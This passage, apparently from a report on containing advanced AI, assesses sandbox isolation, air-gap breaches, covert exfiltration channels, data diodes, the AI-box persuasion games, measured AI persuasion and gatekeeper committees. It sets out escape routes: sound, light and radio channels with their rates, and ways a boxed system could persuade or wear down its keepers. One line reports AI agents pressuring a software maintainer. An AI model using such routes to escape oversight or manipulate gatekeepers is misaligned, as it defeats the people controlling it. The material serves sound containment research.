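The Linux kernel that containers share had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period. Most are probably irrelevant to any one container, since they include flaws in parts of the kernel it can't reach. In a microVM, a kernel flaw generally lets an attacker compromise only the guest's kernel.

But the microVMs were not better on every measure. Arrakis left more risky features within reach than the container did, partly because of one default setting. Firecracker, the engine in E2B, has the tightest filter on calls to the host kernel, allowing only 55, but its two recent flaws could still allow an escape to the host. Both were in code that Firecracker itself needs to run, though nobody had published a complete takeover of a host using either one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov infer that a small attack surface limits which code an attacker can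 reach but does not determine how many bugs that code has.

The counts also depend on how hard people have looked for flaws. The microsandbox engine has no published flaws, but it has no public programme of automated bug-hunting either, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of their ranking on this measure. They also exclude attacks through processor timing, such as Spectre, and attacks by one customer on another.

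Some of the differences come from how the products are run. Daytona's code starts every container in a privileged mode, which blocks four of the seven extra defences the researchers checked. Its maker could change this, but other parts of the product rely on those privileges, which is another case of the compatibility problem. Daytona did install an up-to-date version of runc, while Arrakis had kept the same version of its engine for at least 471 days and missed fixes for two serious flaws. Arrakis still has the stronger barrier, so an operator choosing between the two would have to weigh that against the missing fixes.

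For a capable AI agent, the evidence favours microVMs or a substitute kernel over plain containers, though by less than the theory suggests. A container's boundary runs through a large old kernel, so its designers have to find every path across it, while a boundary underneath the old software has far fewer paths to cover. MicroVMs and substitute kernels are in a sense retrofits too, because they run ordinary software that was not written for the new boundary. The Anderson panel proposed this approach in 1972 as the "shared machine", with a security kernel beneath several virtual machines, each running whatever operating system its user preferred.

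### Late additions that held up

Web browsers are a successful example. Google's Chrome ran web pages in sandboxed processes from its release in 2008, but pages from different sites could share a process, for example when a news page contained an advertisement from another site. An attacker who took over that process, or who used Spectre, might read another site's data. In 2018, after several years of work, Google turned on *site isolation* for desktop users, which gives each site its own process. Google estimated that this increased Chrome's memory use by 10–13%.

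The retrofit worked partly because operating systems already kept processes apart and web standards already defined which site could read what. Chrome's engineers mostly had to enforce an existing rule with a stronger boundary. They were still limited by compatibility, because some older websites need pages at different addresses within one domain to control each other. Chrome therefore generally separates whole domains and keeps those pages together.

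The best evidence that isolation can be built to a very high standard is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose designers planned from the start to prove it correct. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a computer-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Writing the kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly two person-years, and the proof, including its tools, took about twenty. seL4 comes close to meeting the panel's third requirement, which Multics never did.

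In 2009, the seL4 proof assumed, among other things, that the compiler, hardware, start-up code and assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, and showed that the kernel enforces access rights and blocks leaks through stored data. The proof still does not cover timing channels, and Spectre showed that the assumption about hardware can be false. The proof also does not establish that the access rights are wise. If an administrator gives an agent a connection to a badly secured package registry, seL4 will maintain that connection.

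A verified kernel can also be added after a system has been designed. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers put seL4 underneath existing software on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and moved some of that software into virtual machines. Klein and colleagues reported in 2018 that professional attackers who had been given full control of one virtual machine could not break out of it or disrupt the rest of the aircraft. The Anderson panel pointed out that a failed attack proves little by itself, but here the kernel enforcing the separation had also been formally verified. The engineers did not have to fix the old software inside the virtual machine, which remained as vulnerable as before.

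## Air-gapped networks that were breached

An air gap leaves an attacker no network connection to use, so it doesn't depend on a kernel or hypervisor being free of flaws. Attackers have still got into air-gapped networks, mostly by putting their software on something that people carried inside. The best-documented cases involve spies and saboteurs trying to get in from outside. A boxed AI system would start inside, so the most relevant details are what came back out and how the victims discovered the breach.

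### agent.btz in US military networks

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency noticed a program on a classified military network trying to signal to a controller outside it. The program, agent.btz, was a worm, which copies itself from one computer to another. Nakashima (2011) reports in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* that it had infected both the network that the Defense and State departments use for secret material and a separate one for top-secret intelligence. William Lynn, who became deputy defense secretary the following year, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pentagon's New Cyberstrategy* that until then the Pentagon had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

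The worm crossed the gap on thumb drives, copying itself onto any drive plugged into an infected computer, which could then infect the next computer. Accounts of the first infection differ. Lynn (2010), in *Defending a New Domain*, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a drive, which someone then plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Some of Nakashima's sources described an accident in Afghanistan, where someone used a drive at an internet café and later plugged it into a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

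Some officers who worked on the clean-up doubted that spies were responsible. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reported that agent.btz was a variant of an older worm that the security firm Symantec had rated a "very low" risk. Lynn insisted on the link to a foreign intelligence service but agreed that the worm was not very capable. The doubters' version is more worrying for anyone relying on an air gap, because it would mean that a mediocre program got into top-secret computers without anyone aiming it at them.

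Nobody established how long the worm had been there. It had appeared on the military computers of a NATO government in June 2008, four months before the Americans found it on their own computers. Officials told Nakashima that they had no evidence that it ever reached its controller or delivered a secret document. An officer quoted by Shachtman was less sure, saying it was unclear how much information the worm had taken and whether any had got out. Although the air gap failed to keep the worm out, it probably stopped secrets from leaving, because the classified networks had only very thin connections to the internet and the worm would have had great difficulty getting instructions or sending files.

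The isolation also helped the analysts find the worm. A program trying to contact an outside controller is much easier to notice on a network where nothing should be calling out than among the traffic of an ordinary office network. This only works on a program that tries to communicate. If agent.btz had only saved what it found for the next thumb drive, the analysts might have taken much longer to notice it.

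Most of the known damage came from the response. Cleaning the networks took nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman, and the Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. General Kevin Chilton, who led the command responsible for defending the networks, asked how many computers were on them and still had no answer after more than a month. The ban was unpopular because troops relied on the drives. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon computer networks attacked* described officers in Iraq and Afghanistan who wore drives loaded with crucial information on lanyards. People who need to move data between separate networks will find some way to carry it, and stricter isolation leaves them more to move by hand.

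The new defences also did not stop someone with legitimate access from leaking files. Nakashima notes that a huge number of classified files later reached WikiLeaks, and that the US government charged an Army intelligence analyst with passing them on.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the useful form of the metal from the rest. The plant's control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, took over industrial controllers of a kind Iran had bought, changed the speed of the motors they controlled, and hid the changes from the plant's operators.

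Stuxnet entered the Natanz plant from outside, although early reports claimed it had escaped from there. Each copy kept a log of the computers it had passed through, and researchers at Symantec and another security firm, Kaspersky, used these logs to trace the infections to five companies and organisations closely linked to Iran's nuclear programme (Grooten, 2014, *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*). According to an analysis quoted by the security writer Schneier in *More on Stuxnet*, the attackers did not have to get through the plant's own defences, because contractors with weaker security sooner or later carried their infected devices inside.

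It is less clear how the worm reached the contractors. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed* reports that researchers questioned the usual assumption that it arrived on USB sticks. According to Symantec's dossier, one copy infected its first computer about 12 hours after its makers compiled it, which leaves little time to get a drive into an Iranian company (though Symantec warns that some of the clocks may have been wrong). A removable drive is still the most likely way the worm crossed the final air gap. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that the plant's staff may have unknowingly carried it in from their own infected computers.

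Because the target computer was unlikely to have internet access, Stuxnet's makers had to build in everything the worm would need before releasing it. Symantec speculated that they would have needed the plant's design documents, a working replica of its equipment, and five to ten core developers working for six months. The air gap did not stop the attack, but it made the attack take much more work. It also kept the attackers from looking around inside the network and adjusting their plan. This protection would probably be weaker against a capable AI system, which could examine the equipment and work out what to do without instructions from outside.

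The oldest copy of Stuxnet in Symantec's timeline dates from June 2009, a year before a Belarusian security firm reported the worm. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an earlier version, apparently active by late 2007, that closed valves on some of the centrifuges. So Stuxnet may have gone unnoticed for two and a half years. It was exposed because it spread to computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines by September 2010, about 60% of them in Iran. A version that copied itself less freely might have stayed hidden longer, but it would have been less likely to reach a computer that nobody connects to a network.

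The physical damage from Stuxnet is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Albright and colleagues found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to 10% of these centrifuges normally broke each year, or about 220 in three months at a plant that size. The losses were well above normal, but a batch of badly made machines could also have caused them, and the investigators could not confirm that the plant used the exact equipment Stuxnet searched for. Their best evidence was the normal motor frequency listed in the code, 1,064 hertz, which matched the figure an official had given for Iran's centrifuges in 2008, before Stuxnet became public.

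They called their assessment preliminary. By October 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), where all three worked, was saying without qualification that the worm had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. Production of enriched uranium nevertheless rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted the institute's conclusion that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme but did not stop it, or even delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

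Unlike agent.btz, Stuxnet did not need to send anything back, which matters for containment. The saboteurs wanted an effect inside the plant, so they only had to cross the gap once, in one direction.

### GoldenJackal and the tools made for crossing

Stealing files is harder, because the data has to come out again. *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), by the Slovak security firm ESET, describes an espionage group that built tools for this purpose. ESET found that the group had targeted air-gapped systems at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. The group then used a newer set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country on various occasions between May 2022 and March 2024.

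TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal sensitive information. Nobody has established who the group works for, though SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* mentions small overlaps with Turla, a group linked to Russia. ESET published its account more than five years after the first known activity at the embassy, and attacks on the EU organisation had continued for 22 months. This is a much clearer case than agent.btz of an air gap failing to keep information in.

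GoldenJackal's methods fit a pattern that ESET (2021) had already described in a review of every publicly known malware toolkit built to attack air-gapped networks. ESET counted 17 toolkits over 15 years, four of which became known in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows computers, used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and did some form of spying. At least one was also capable of sabotage.

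Most of these tools worked through an internet-connected computer, usually in the same organisation as the isolated network. The attackers infected that computer first, often by email. When an employee plugged in a USB drive, the malware copied itself onto it. When the employee, unaware of the infection, later used the drive on an isolated machine, the malware ran there and saved stolen files to the drive. Once the drive was back in the first computer, the malware sent the files out over the internet. In a few cases the attackers seem to have had an accomplice on site, who prepared the drive and collected it by hand.

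About half of the tools only carried information out. Their makers had to decide in advance which files to look for and could not change the instructions afterwards. The others could also carry commands in, but most accepted only a few simple ones, such as copying files that matched a pattern or running a particular program. So attackers who breached an air gap generally had poor control over what happened behind it.

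An AI system that wanted to escape would not need instructions, but it would still need a receiver outside the network. In nearly all these cases, the attackers had already set one up, either an infected computer or an accomplice. A file that an AI system hides on a drive does nothing until an outside computer runs it or a person acts on it. This helps the people containing the system, but it helps less if they are taking code out of the network to run it.

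The review also found that simple precautions would have blocked many of the attacks. More than three-quarters of the tools relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts a program automatically when someone inserts a drive. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files over the previous decade. An air gap makes it harder to install such patches, and ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warned in the firm's announcement that isolation does not protect outdated systems or make up for employees' poor habits.

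### Industrial air gaps that were never complete

Operators of factories, pipelines and power stations often say that an air gap protects their control systems. In May 2011, Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, told a House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, the department had never found a control network fully separate from the company's business network. It found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

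Each of these connections has an ordinary use. Managers want production figures on their office computers, equipment suppliers want to diagnose faults without sending an engineer, and staff want to check a machine from another building. If nobody keeps a list of the connections, one can easily stay in place after it is no longer needed. Someone who says the plant has an air gap may be describing how the network was originally designed.

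In January 2003, a fast-spreading worm called Slammer infected the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. It spread from a contractor's network to the operating company's, over a line that bypassed the company's firewall, and from there to the plant's. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, but the reactor was already shut down and no harm followed. Slammer's makers had not aimed it at power stations, and it reached the plant without a thumb drive or an accomplice.

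McGurk's figures are good evidence that operators' own descriptions of their isolation were unreliable, although the companies assessed may not have been typical and the figures are now 15 years old. The connections led to business networks, which usually have their own firewalls, so an intruder from the internet would still have had to get through the firewall and the business network to control a plant. A supposed air gap may even be worse than a known connection, because operators who believe in it have less reason to install patches or watch for intruders.

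### Sound, light, heat and radio

Researchers have shown many ways to get data out of a computer that has no network connection. These covert channels are like the ones Lampson described on shared machines, but they use physical effects that spread through the room. In *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (2013), Hanspach and Goetz passed data between laptops using sound too high for most people to hear. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many others, including *AirHopper* (2014), *BitWhisper* (2015), *Fansmitter* (2016), *LED-it-GO* (2017) and *ODINI* (2018).

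The table gives the best reported rates. The last column shows how long a 256-bit encryption key would take at that speed.

| Signal | Distance | Top rate | Receiver needed | Time to send a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pitched sound from laptop speakers | Up to about 20 metres | 20 bits a second | Infected laptop with a microphone | 13 seconds |
| Noise of cooling fans | Up to 8 metres | 900 bits an hour | Phone with a microphone | 17 minutes |
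| Light on the front of a disk drive | Line of sight | 4,000 bits a second | Light sensor or camera | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Heat | Up to 40 centimetres | 8 bits an hour | Infected computer alongside | 32 hours |
| Radio waves from display hardware | Up to 7 metres | 480 bits a second | Phone with an FM radio | About half a second |
| Magnetic field of the processor | Up to 1.5 metres | 40 bits a second | Magnetic sensor | 6 seconds |

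Every method in the table requires malicious software already running on the isolated computer and a suitable receiver within range. The computer also needs the right parts, such as speakers for the first method and fans for the second. The defences are mostly physical, such as banning phones from the room, covering the lights and keeping computers apart. A Faraday cage blocks the radio signals, but Guri and colleagues designed the magnetic method to work through one.

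As with the slow channels on shared computers, large files are fairly safe, because a terabyte would take about 63 years to send even at 4,000 bits a second. A thief could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, and this difference is probably the main reason attackers have preferred drives.

ESET's review found no publicly analysed attack that had used any of these methods, despite some alleged sightings. It advised defenders to deal with USB drives first, which seems right for most organisations. But the finding covers only malware up to 2021, so it does not apply to all spying on emissions. Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer, described in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987) how his service listened to the sound of a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London in 1956. Wim van Eck showed in 1985 that an eavesdropper with little more than a television receiver could reconstruct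 the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. Neither method needs malware, because the equipment gives off the signal in normal use. The US government has long had standards, known as TEMPEST, for shielding equipment against such eavesdropping.

A boxed AI system is the software running on the isolated machine, so it lacks only the receiver. An operator can remove most of the receivers in the table by keeping phones, cameras and other computers out of the room, however capable the system is.

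### One-way links

Many organisations that want an air gap also need a regular flow of data across it. A *data diode* is a device that lets data through in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a light source at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end. Nothing at the receiving end can produce light, so no software there, however capable, can send a signal back along the fibre. A firewall is a much weaker barrier because it is a program that decides which traffic to allow, and programs can contain mistakes.

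A diode also prevents the sender from getting confirmation that the data arrived. Ordinary network software relies on the receiver to confirm each delivery and request anything missing. With a diode, the sender has to add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors, or send everything more than once in case a copy arrives incomplete.

The direction of a data diode determines what it prevents. A power station can point one outwards to send readings out while blocking incoming commands. An intelligence agency can point one inwards to receive reports without letting documents out through the same link. Offline AI training could similarly use an inward diode to supply data to the computers without letting the model's files out through it.

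An inward diode can still deliver a malicious file. If the Pentagon had used inward diodes instead of thumb drives, agent.btz might still have entered in a document, but it could not have sent anything back through them. A diode also secures only one link, so people can bypass it by carrying data on a device. An outward diode at Natanz would have blocked attacks over the network, but not an infected device brought in by a contractor. GoldenJackal's thefts relied on people carrying drives back out, so an inward diode would have helped only if the organisation had also stopped them from doing so.

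Diodes are also a poor fit for an AI system that people want to talk to, because questions must go in and answers must come out. An operator could use two diodes pointing in opposite directions, but together they make a two-way connection. This may still be worth doing, because each direction then has a single known path where a checker can inspect everything that passes. Safety then depends on how good the checker is.

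### Why there is no failure rate

The known cases are not enough to estimate what share of air-gapped networks attackers have breached. Organisations whose air gaps hold have nothing to announce, and security firms don't write reports about them, which makes air gaps look less secure than they are. Victims may also fail to notice a breach or keep it secret, which has the opposite effect.

Suppose there are N air-gapped networks, that attackers breach a share p of them, and that a share d of those breaches becomes public. The number of known cases is then

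K = N × p × d.

With 10,000 air-gapped networks and 20 publicly known breaches, both invented figures, attackers would have breached 0.2% of the networks if every breach became public, and 20% if only one in a hundred did. The same 20 cases are therefore consistent with an excellent barrier or a rather poor one. The real number of networks and the share of breaches that become public are both unknown. ESET's count does not help much, because it is a count of tools, and attackers can use one tool against many networks.

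There is good reason to think that d is well below 1. Security firms find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and ESET points out that air-gapped computers send none. Three of the 17 toolsets on ESET's list are known only from leaked documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017 as Vault 7. According to the documents, the tools were in use between 2013 and 2016, yet ESET had never found a sample of any of them.

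The known cases probably also over-represent careless attackers. Analysts found agent.btz because it kept calling its controller, and Stuxnet because it spread to thousands of computers that were not its targets. A more careful attacker might have avoided both mistakes. This bias is a bigger problem than the missing denominator for anyone using these cases to judge how well an air gap would contain a very capable AI system, since such a system might well be careful.

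McGurk's inspection figures are somewhat better evidence in one respect, because his department counted connections at sites whether or not anyone had attacked them. To estimate a breach rate similarly, investigators would have to sample air-gapped networks without knowing their history and then search every machine. The owners of the most secret networks are unlikely to let them publish the results.

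## The AI-box games

In the air-gap cases, people mostly carried things across without knowing it. A boxed AI that can talk can also ask someone to let it out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, set out to show that asking could work. He was answering people who proposed to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers, until they felt sure it was safe. They often added that they could always refuse to release it, and couldn't imagine anything even a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people, could say to change their minds.

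Yudkowsky believed that such an AI could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Since nobody had one to test, he offered to play the AI himself over a private chat channel. The other player would be the gatekeeper, who talks to the boxed AI and can let it out. The gatekeeper could resolve in advance, as firmly as they liked, to refuse, and Yudkowsky would pay them if they kept the AI in the box.

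### The rules

The first two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller protocol and said he had already followed its restrictions on the AI player.

- *What counts as a win:* the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count. Nor does getting them to accept something that a real AI could obviously use to get loose, such as the plans for a machine.
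- *The AI player* may lie and manipulate within the conversation, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- *The gatekeeper* must keep talking until the minimum time is up, and may not consult friends or destroy the AI for arguing. They may otherwise resist however they like, by logic, by flat refusal or by dropping out of character.
- *Events in the story* are mostly up to the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that here it is, and can also supply the results of any test.
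- *Secrecy:* neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Some of these rules make the AI's task easier than it would be in reality, because the gatekeeper has sole power to release it and cannot walk away. But the definition of a win makes the task much harder, because the gatekeeper must decide to free the AI. A real system wouldn't need that decision if a developer would run its code or add a site to its allowlist.

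### The known results

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean that July with $20 at stake. Both let him out. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In his essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he said he checked that they could afford to lose the money, then played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

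Justin Corwin ran a longer series of 26 trials. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Yudkowsky's gatekeepers approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, whereas Corwin approached his own subjects and set no time limit. The page says both men got out on many occasions but not all, and gives no separate count of Corwin's wins.

The best-documented later games are those of a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost as the AI in January 2013 and tried again that September. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that he won one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a player called SoundLogic. He had tightened the rules so that a gatekeeper could no longer type "k" after every message or read other websites during the game. He recommended that AI players write a script beforehand and rely on emotional trickery, but he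 doubted that there is any easy, universal trigger for controlling people. A third person read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. By the end of 2013 Tuxedage counted three wins and three losses as the AI.

One reader of his post recalled a series that was apparently Corwin's, but warned that the memory was "extremely fallible". In this account every gatekeeper gave in except one woman, who thought AI research immoral and held out by refusing to discuss release past a certain point. The account is weak evidence about the number of wins, but her refusal to argue is a notable method.

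| AI player | Games | Wins for the AI | Gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | People who said no AI could persuade them |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | People who offered him large sums |
| Corwin | 26 | Many, but no reliable count | People he approached |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 6 | 3 | Volunteers |
| "Ra" | 1 | 1 | A believer that a superintelligence could escape |

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes the last game, in which the gatekeeper let Ra out. The list is probably incomplete and may favour AI wins, because gatekeepers have less reason to write about an uneventful two-hour game. Tuxedage thought gatekeepers should win by default and called the exceptions a "statistical anomaly".

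### From a human player to a more capable system

The people playing the AI had ordinary human abilities, communicated by typing for a couple of hours, and had nothing real to offer. If they could still persuade someone who had resolved to refuse, a more persuasive system should succeed at least as often with the same person. A real AI could also compose long replies instantly, make offers it could keep, and try another gatekeeper the next day.

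In a 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky said the games were meant to show that people were wrong to say that nothing could convince them against their will. One fair win is enough to show that, but it is weak evidence of how often gatekeepers would give in. Three wins in five games give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 95% for that rate, and even this assumes the five gatekeepers were a random sample, which they weren't. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

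His story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a different argument that a boxed system could escape. In it, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and notices the stars changing brightness in a pattern. People work out that the pattern is a message, and that their universe is a simulation run by slower-thinking beings outside. The humans have a very long time to think between messages. They learn how the outer world works from a few scraps of information, hide how much they know, and eventually take control of that world.

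Vinge's prisoner also had more time to think than the masters, but Yudkowsky adds in his story that a fast and careful thinker may need surprisingly little evidence. The story is persuasive partly because readers identify with the people in the box and can easily see that they would treat every message as a clue. But it can't establish how much a real system could learn from a narrow channel. Thinking for longer helps to extract what the data contain, but it can't determine which of two outer worlds is real if the data fit both equally well.

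In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers argued that a perfectly leakproof box would be pointless because a useful system needs an output, and that any information people get from it has some influence on what they do next.

Chalmers's claim of "some influence" is hard to dispute, but that influence could be weak or strong. A weather forecast influences whether people carry umbrellas without raising any concern about manipulation. His argument leads to an escape only if the influence is strong enough and the system can steer it. Chalmers also considered limiting what the system learns about the outside world, which would make steering harder, because it is difficult to manipulate people one knows nothing about. Developers of language models have mostly given up this protection by training them on enormous amounts of human writing.

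### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how an AI would persuade them. This makes sense for refuting their claim, but an organisation would presumably choose gatekeepers for different qualities, and would train them. Corwin's subjects were less self-selected, so his series would be the better evidence if more were known about it.

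The lack of real stakes is a bigger problem. A gatekeeper in a game knows that nothing will happen if they give in, so they may do it out of curiosity or because it makes a better story. Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums and only one of the three played for large sums, as one would expect if money makes gatekeepers more determined to resist. The gatekeeper who released him in a game for a large sum later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money. Five games are too few to show whether the money mattered. If it made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, Yudkowsky would still have won both of the small-sum games 30% of the time.

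Real stakes could also work in the AI's favour. A real gatekeeper might have a sick child and a system that appears able to help, or might come to believe that a less careful rival will finish first. In the game, the gatekeeper knows that a promised cure isn't real. Because the stakes are low, the games probably overstate how easily an AI could get out by frightening someone or wearing them down, and understate what it could do with a genuine offer.

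The games are harder to judge because the transcripts are unpublished. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that readers would otherwise reassure themselves that they wouldn't have fallen for that particular argument. He had a point, since an AI player would choose different arguments for a different person. But without the transcripts, readers also can't rule out that the AI player used an argument that works only in a game. For example, an AI player might suggest that a win would make people take the danger of AI more seriously, which could appeal to a gatekeeper who already worried about it. Yudkowsky denied using any "super-clever special trick" and said he "did it the hard way". As a partial solution, Hal Finney, a reader, proposed that the gatekeeper answer questions in public beforehand to show how firm they were.

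The gatekeeper who lost the expensive game still supported boxing afterwards, so whatever Yudkowsky said was not a general refutation of the idea. SoundLogic later no longer stood by the decision to release Tuxedage, and described it as something like a temporary phase. Such a change of mind would help little with a real box, because the AI only has to persuade the gatekeeper for as long as it takes to open it.

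### Why prisoners rarely talk their way out

Prisoners talk to guards every day and have strong reasons to want to leave, yet they very rarely persuade a guard to let them out. Critics of the AI-box games see this as a much larger experiment than the games, with real stakes. It does suggest that ordinary human persuasion usually fails against someone with training and a job to lose.

One objection to the comparison with prisons is that prisoners are no cleverer than their guards, whereas the worry is about a system that is cleverer. Prisons also don't depend on one person's resolve, because a guard who gives in still has to get the prisoner past colleagues, locked doors and head counts. The rarity of escapes may therefore be better evidence for layers of security than for guards' ability to resist persuasion.

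Prisoners who do get help tend to ask for something smaller than release. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a New York prison using tools that an employee had smuggled in after they befriended her. Yudkowsky's rules would not count this as a win, since she never opened a gate. A boxed AI could likewise ask for an extra file or a relaxed setting, each of which looks harmless by itself. (AI agents have already put pressure on a real software maintainer, in a case that belongs with the misconfigured tests of 2026.)

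An AI could also have far more conversations than a prisoner. If each has a probability p of producing a release, and n conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one release over a thousand conversations is 63%. That figure is too high if keepers notice failed attempts, because they may shut the system down after the first one. The risk could also be higher than 63% if the system learns from each refusal and the keepers don't tell each other about the attempts.

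### Measured persuasion by AI

For years the evidence about AI persuasion came from people pretending to be AI systems. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested real systems in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told which kind of partner they had.

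The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it by about 13. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, though the gain could be chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

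The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

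In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, although the sums were small.

Like these conversations, a gatekeeper's would be typed, private and with a partner who wants something. But the participants had not resolved to resist, had no duty to refuse and lost almost nothing by agreeing. Moving an average of 13 points on a policy question is also very different from deciding to break a rule. Someone whose support for releasing the AI rose 13 points from 5 out of 100 would still be firmly against it. Gatekeepers would also know that they were talking to an AI that might be trying to manipulate them. This may put them on their guard, though Hackenburg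 and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make the messages less persuasive.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who started out opposed to the policy (8.7 points) than among those more in favour (3.7), so initial disagreement was not much protection against it. The lead was only slightly smaller among people who knew the subject well. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. That drop matters a great deal for elections but hardly at all for a gatekeeper, who can open the box in the same conversation.

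The argument from the games relied on the assumption that an AI could be more persuasive than a skilled human. The study now provides evidence for this, at least in short text conversations with strangers. There is still very little direct evidence that an AI that can persuade survey participants could also persuade a trained and suspicious gatekeeper.

The result with slower, shorter replies also suggests a simple precaution, which is to limit how much a boxed system writes and make it wait before answering. This might reduce its persuasiveness to that of a very good human debater, which is still considerable. The limits would also make the system less useful to anyone who needed long answers.

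### Committees, and removing the gatekeeper

The most natural remedy is to require several people to agree. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, independent of the others. If three gatekeepers must all agree, its chance falls to 0.3³, or 2.7%. If any of the three can open the box alone, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A committee therefore helps only if no member can open the box alone. One variant Yudkowsky suggested has this weakness, because each member has promised to free the AI only with the others' consent but is physically able to do so without it.

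The 2.7% also depends on the members being independent, which they rarely are. They usually share a profession and an employer, so an argument that works on one may work on all of them. They may also persuade one another, so the AI may only have to win over the most respected member. Yudkowsky's variant lets the AI speak to members in secret, so it could try to turn them against each other. Making all conversations visible to the whole committee would help prevent this. Including a member who never reads the AI's messages and judges only the others' case for release would also be sensible.

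A stricter version gives the power to release the system only to people who never talk to it. The system then has to persuade one of its users to argue for its release, and that user has to persuade the people with that power using only human abilities. This is probably the best arrangement for preventing a deliberate release, and it requires few extra resources. But the user can pass on the AI's own arguments, and users are likely to become more sympathetic the longer the system has been useful to them.

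Operators could go further and give nobody a way to release the system, for example by having software delete it after each task. That would leave no gatekeeper to persuade, but whoever maintains the software could still be asked to change it. The system could also still affect the outside world through its users. A developer might install a coding agent's fix, for example, without ever deciding to let anything out. Protecting such users means restricting what the AI may say, as in systems that only answer questions.

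## Question-answering systems with a narrow output

If a boxed AI has its best chance of persuading a gatekeeper in long conversations, the obvious remedy is to limit how much it can say. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

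An oracle rewarded for correct answers could be dangerous because it would have an incentive to gain more computing power and to control which questions people ask. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in *Human Compatible* (2019). He still wrote that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers instead of a general-purpose agent.

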